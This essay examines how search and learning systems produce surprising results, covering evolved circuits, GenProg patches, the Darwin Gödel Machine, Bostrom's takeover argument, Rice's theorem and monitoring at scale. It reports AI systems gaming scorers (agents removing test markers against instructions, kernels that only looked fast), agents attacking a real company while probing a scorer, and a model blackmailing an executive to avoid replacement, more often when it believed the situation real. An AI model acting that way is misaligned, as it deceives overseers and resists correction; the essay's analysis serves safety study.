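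Most of the evidence suggests that researchers could control these systems. They could stop any of the evolutionary runs, change the score and start again. Some fixes took several attempts, as with the Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves during the test. But these systems were an easy test of control, because most could act only on one chip or inside a simulator, and none could plan to prevent a restart.

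Few of the cases involved software that improved itself, and some of those results were fairly predictable. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot ended with similar scores. Its agents soon wrote themselves better editing tools, as did those of a separate project, and a programmer could have guessed that they would. The Q\*bert networks could not modify themselves, yet the best of three runs averaged about 50 times as many points as the worst. Three runs of each system are too few to measure the variation well, but these results don't suggest that self-modification was the main source of surprise.

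### Bostrom's argument from evolved circuits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the circuits in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. He is answering the proposal that people should build AI as a tool, like a route planner, instead of as an agent that pursues goals. His argument has four steps:

1. A powerful tool would probably search a huge range of possible solutions for one that meets a formal criterion.
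2. Even weak searches sometimes meet the criterion in ways that nobody intended, as the evolved circuits did.
3. A much stronger search could find solutions that are harmful as well as strange. It might also plan its own work, and the plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.
4. Calling a system a tool therefore does not make it safe.

The cases support the second step well. Bostrom adds a case that involves no software. When researchers bred flour beetles for smaller populations, the beetles became less fertile and developed more slowly, as one might expect, but they also ate each other more.

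The cases give less support to the third step. Stronger searches can exploit an evaluator's errors more, as the calculations with merit and error showed, but none of the evolutionary searches planned anything. Bostrom writes that the searches of his day were harmless because they were too weak to find a plan for taking over the world. His warning about such plans therefore depends on reasoning about future systems, which may be sound, but the radio circuit is not evidence for it.

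Bostrom's retelling also makes the circuits sound more capable than they were. In a passage quoted in The Conversation's *what is superintelligence?*, he writes that the algorithm had "MacGyver-like" turned its board into a makeshift radio receiver. He says this produced the desired oscillation, but the signal was weak and its frequency wandered. He also writes that some circuits sensed whether an oscilloscope was monitoring the board, which a reader could easily take to mean that they behaved differently when somebody was watching. In fact, they only needed the oscilloscope as a path to ground.

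### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, makes the more careful claim that people cannot predict exactly what a mind smarter than their own will do. He calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a person with vastly increased intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not predict all its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. The article explicitly rejects the conclusion that people can know nothing about a smarter mind.

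An imaginary program called RandomBlue shows the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Before each turn, an onlooker writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The onlooker is equally unsure about either program's next move but should expect very different games. If the onlooker gives a total probability of 10% on every turn to moves that would in fact lose, RandomBlue's chance of getting through 40 turns without making one is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Deep Blue plays the move its search rates highest, so when that move looks bad, the onlooker should suspect that it is better than it looks.

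When an evolutionary search produces a surprising winner, its high score is evidence of merit, but in the simplest calculation that includes both merit and error, half of the winning score was error. A surprising patch or kernel is therefore a reason for both hope and suspicion.

Yudkowsky's reasoning fits the cases in one respect. People can predict the outcome that a system selects for, which in these cases was a high score. As expected, GenProg's patches passed their tests and Sakana's kernels looked fast. But people could not assume that a high score meant a working program. If they had known that the evaluator was weak, they could have predicted that high-scoring programs might not work.

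Deep Blue's moves were hard to predict because it played better than its programmers. GenProg was not a better programmer than its developers, but they could not foresee its patches because it tried too many random edits for anyone to follow. In both cases, people can find out what the program will do by running it, even if they cannot work it out in their heads.

*What is Vingean uncertainty?* extends the idea to a superintelligence with harmful goals, arguing that people could predict its success but not its actions. Such a system would have to be far better than people at many things and consistently pursue a goal. None of the evolved circuits, creatures or patches was like that, so they can't confirm or refute the prediction.

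Arbital also notes that the uncertainty can disappear in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. Designers can use this by keeping the set of operations small.

A program that rewrites itself faces the same difficulty with its next version, because it has to evaluate that version without being able to predict everything it will do. The Gödel machine would deal with this by proving that a rewrite was worthwhile before making it. Current systems instead test each version on benchmarks, which do not cover everything that matters. Suppose that each edit has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard and nobody checks. After 80 edits, the probability that the safeguard is intact is 0.99^80, or 45%. A check after every edit that catches nine breakages in ten raises this to 92%. This risk is specific to repeated self-modification and depends as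 much on the checks as on the program.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide from the code, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem can look like a proof that software is unpredictable.

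To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts every list correctly. For any program P and input x, we could write a new program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its list by a reliable method. The new program sorts every list correctly if P stops on x, but never starts sorting if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

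The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, one way to sort a list is to take the numbers one at a time and insert each in its proper place among those already sorted. Each insertion keeps the sorted part in order, and never loses a number or adds one that wasn't in the list, so the whole list ends up sorted. A program with few possible inputs needs no proof because a computer can test them all, as Hodjat's team did with its signal-routing program.

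Designers can also use a checker that may return "unknown" and accept only the programs it proves correct, though this means rejecting some good ones. Time limits help too, since running a program for one second shows whether it sorts a given list within that time.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. This makes little practical difference, because even 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10^90 different states, far too many to check one by one.

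Rice's theorem applies equally to software that never changes, so it is no reason to think that a self-improving agent is less predictable than a payroll program. In practice, however, a proof covers only the version of a program it was written for, so a program that keeps changing may keep needing new proofs.

### Whether these were ordinary bugs

A 2019 UnHerd essay objects to describing such results as cunning. It discusses a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. When the network rebuilt a photograph from one of its own maps, it restored skylights that were not visible on the map, because it had encoded the details there as variations too faint for people to see. The essay calls this mindless trial and error that followed the instructions exactly, and says "the fault will be entirely ours" if such a shortcut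 ends badly.

The essay is right that the case can be explained without a motive, but blaming the designers does not make the result easier to foresee. In chess, people still have to work out which positions are winning, even though the rules determine the answer.

Search also makes ordinary bugs matter more. An engineer who tests a single program will probably never run into a rare fault in the scoring code, but a search through thousands of programs may well find it and select one that triggers it. The essay allows for this danger, since it warns that machines may follow badly chosen instructions with disastrous results.

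### Small systems and faults that people found

One could also object that the systems were small and that people soon found the faults. Thompson's circuit had 100 cells, and the early digital organisms had fewer than 100 instructions. A fault in a small system may reveal little about a large one built by careful engineers.

But people did not always find the faults quickly. The 2012 claims for GenProg stood for three years before Qi and colleagues checked the patches. A fault that nobody noticed can't become an anecdote, so the known cases can't show that people usually find such faults.

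Larger systems have more people looking after them but also produce far more to inspect. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the field has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work is itself a risk.

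The monitoring figures are more relevant to predictability than these percentages, which describe who does the work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of these decisions, or more than 21,000. A second automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. People found most of the faults in the evolutionary cases by inspection, but at this scale they can inspect only a tiny sample.

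### Evolution compared with gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than random mutation. It calculates how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect the error, then shifts all the numbers slightly in the directions that reduce it. This requires a score that changes smoothly, but a file of correct answers either exists or does not, so there is no slope to follow towards deleting it. One could argue that the evolutionary cases are therefore weak evidence about modern AI.

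The network that hid skylights in its maps is a counterexample because it learned by gradient descent, although UnHerd describes the process as a kind of natural selection. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. It can also use gradients, but it estimates them from many attempts and makes those that earned more reward more likely. The reward need not be smooth, so an attempt that deletes a file can earn a reward and become more likely.

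Gradient training may still be slower to adopt a rare shortcut. In a simple model, a program has two possible behaviours and uses the shortcut with probability p. If the shortcut earns Δ more reward, an average training step with step size 1 raises ln(p / (1 − p)) by

p(1 − p)Δ.

The factor p is there because the program rarely tries a rare shortcut and so rarely learns from it. With Δ = 1, the time before the program uses the shortcut half the time compares with tournament selection as follows:

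| Starting share of the shortcut | Gradient steps | Generations with tournaments of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 110 | About 6 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 9 |

A step and a generation take different amounts of work, so only the change between rows matters. Making the shortcut ten times rarer multiplies training time by about nine but adds only three generations to the evolutionary search. Real training methods often rescale rewards, which changes these figures.

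If the model is roughly right, gradient training gives some protection against shortcuts that a program almost never tries, but little against those it tries often. How often it tries a shortcut depends partly on what it has already learned about code and tests.

### Systems that understand their task

The tests were GenProg's only information about what its developers wanted. A language model can read an instruction and often work out what the writer meant, so it might reject an empty list as an obviously wrong answer to a sorting problem. If misunderstanding were the only cause of specification gaming, better models would do less of it.

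But a model that understands the task can also understand the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers despite an instruction not to change them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

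That aim was easier to predict than the attack, because knowing how a score works helps with almost any scored task. This fits a suggestion on Arbital that people may sometimes be more certain of an agent's strategies than of its goals. The incident is also stronger evidence about loss of control than any of the evolved circuits, because the agents acted against a real company outside their test.

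A model's understanding of its situation can also affect the tests that people use to predict its behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented company, where it could blackmail an executive to try to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gap. Newer models have also since replaced Claude Opus 4. A language model can use anything in a scenario that seems artificial as a cue, so test writers have much more to disguise than they did with the Avida organisms, which at first relied only on the test's fixed inputs.
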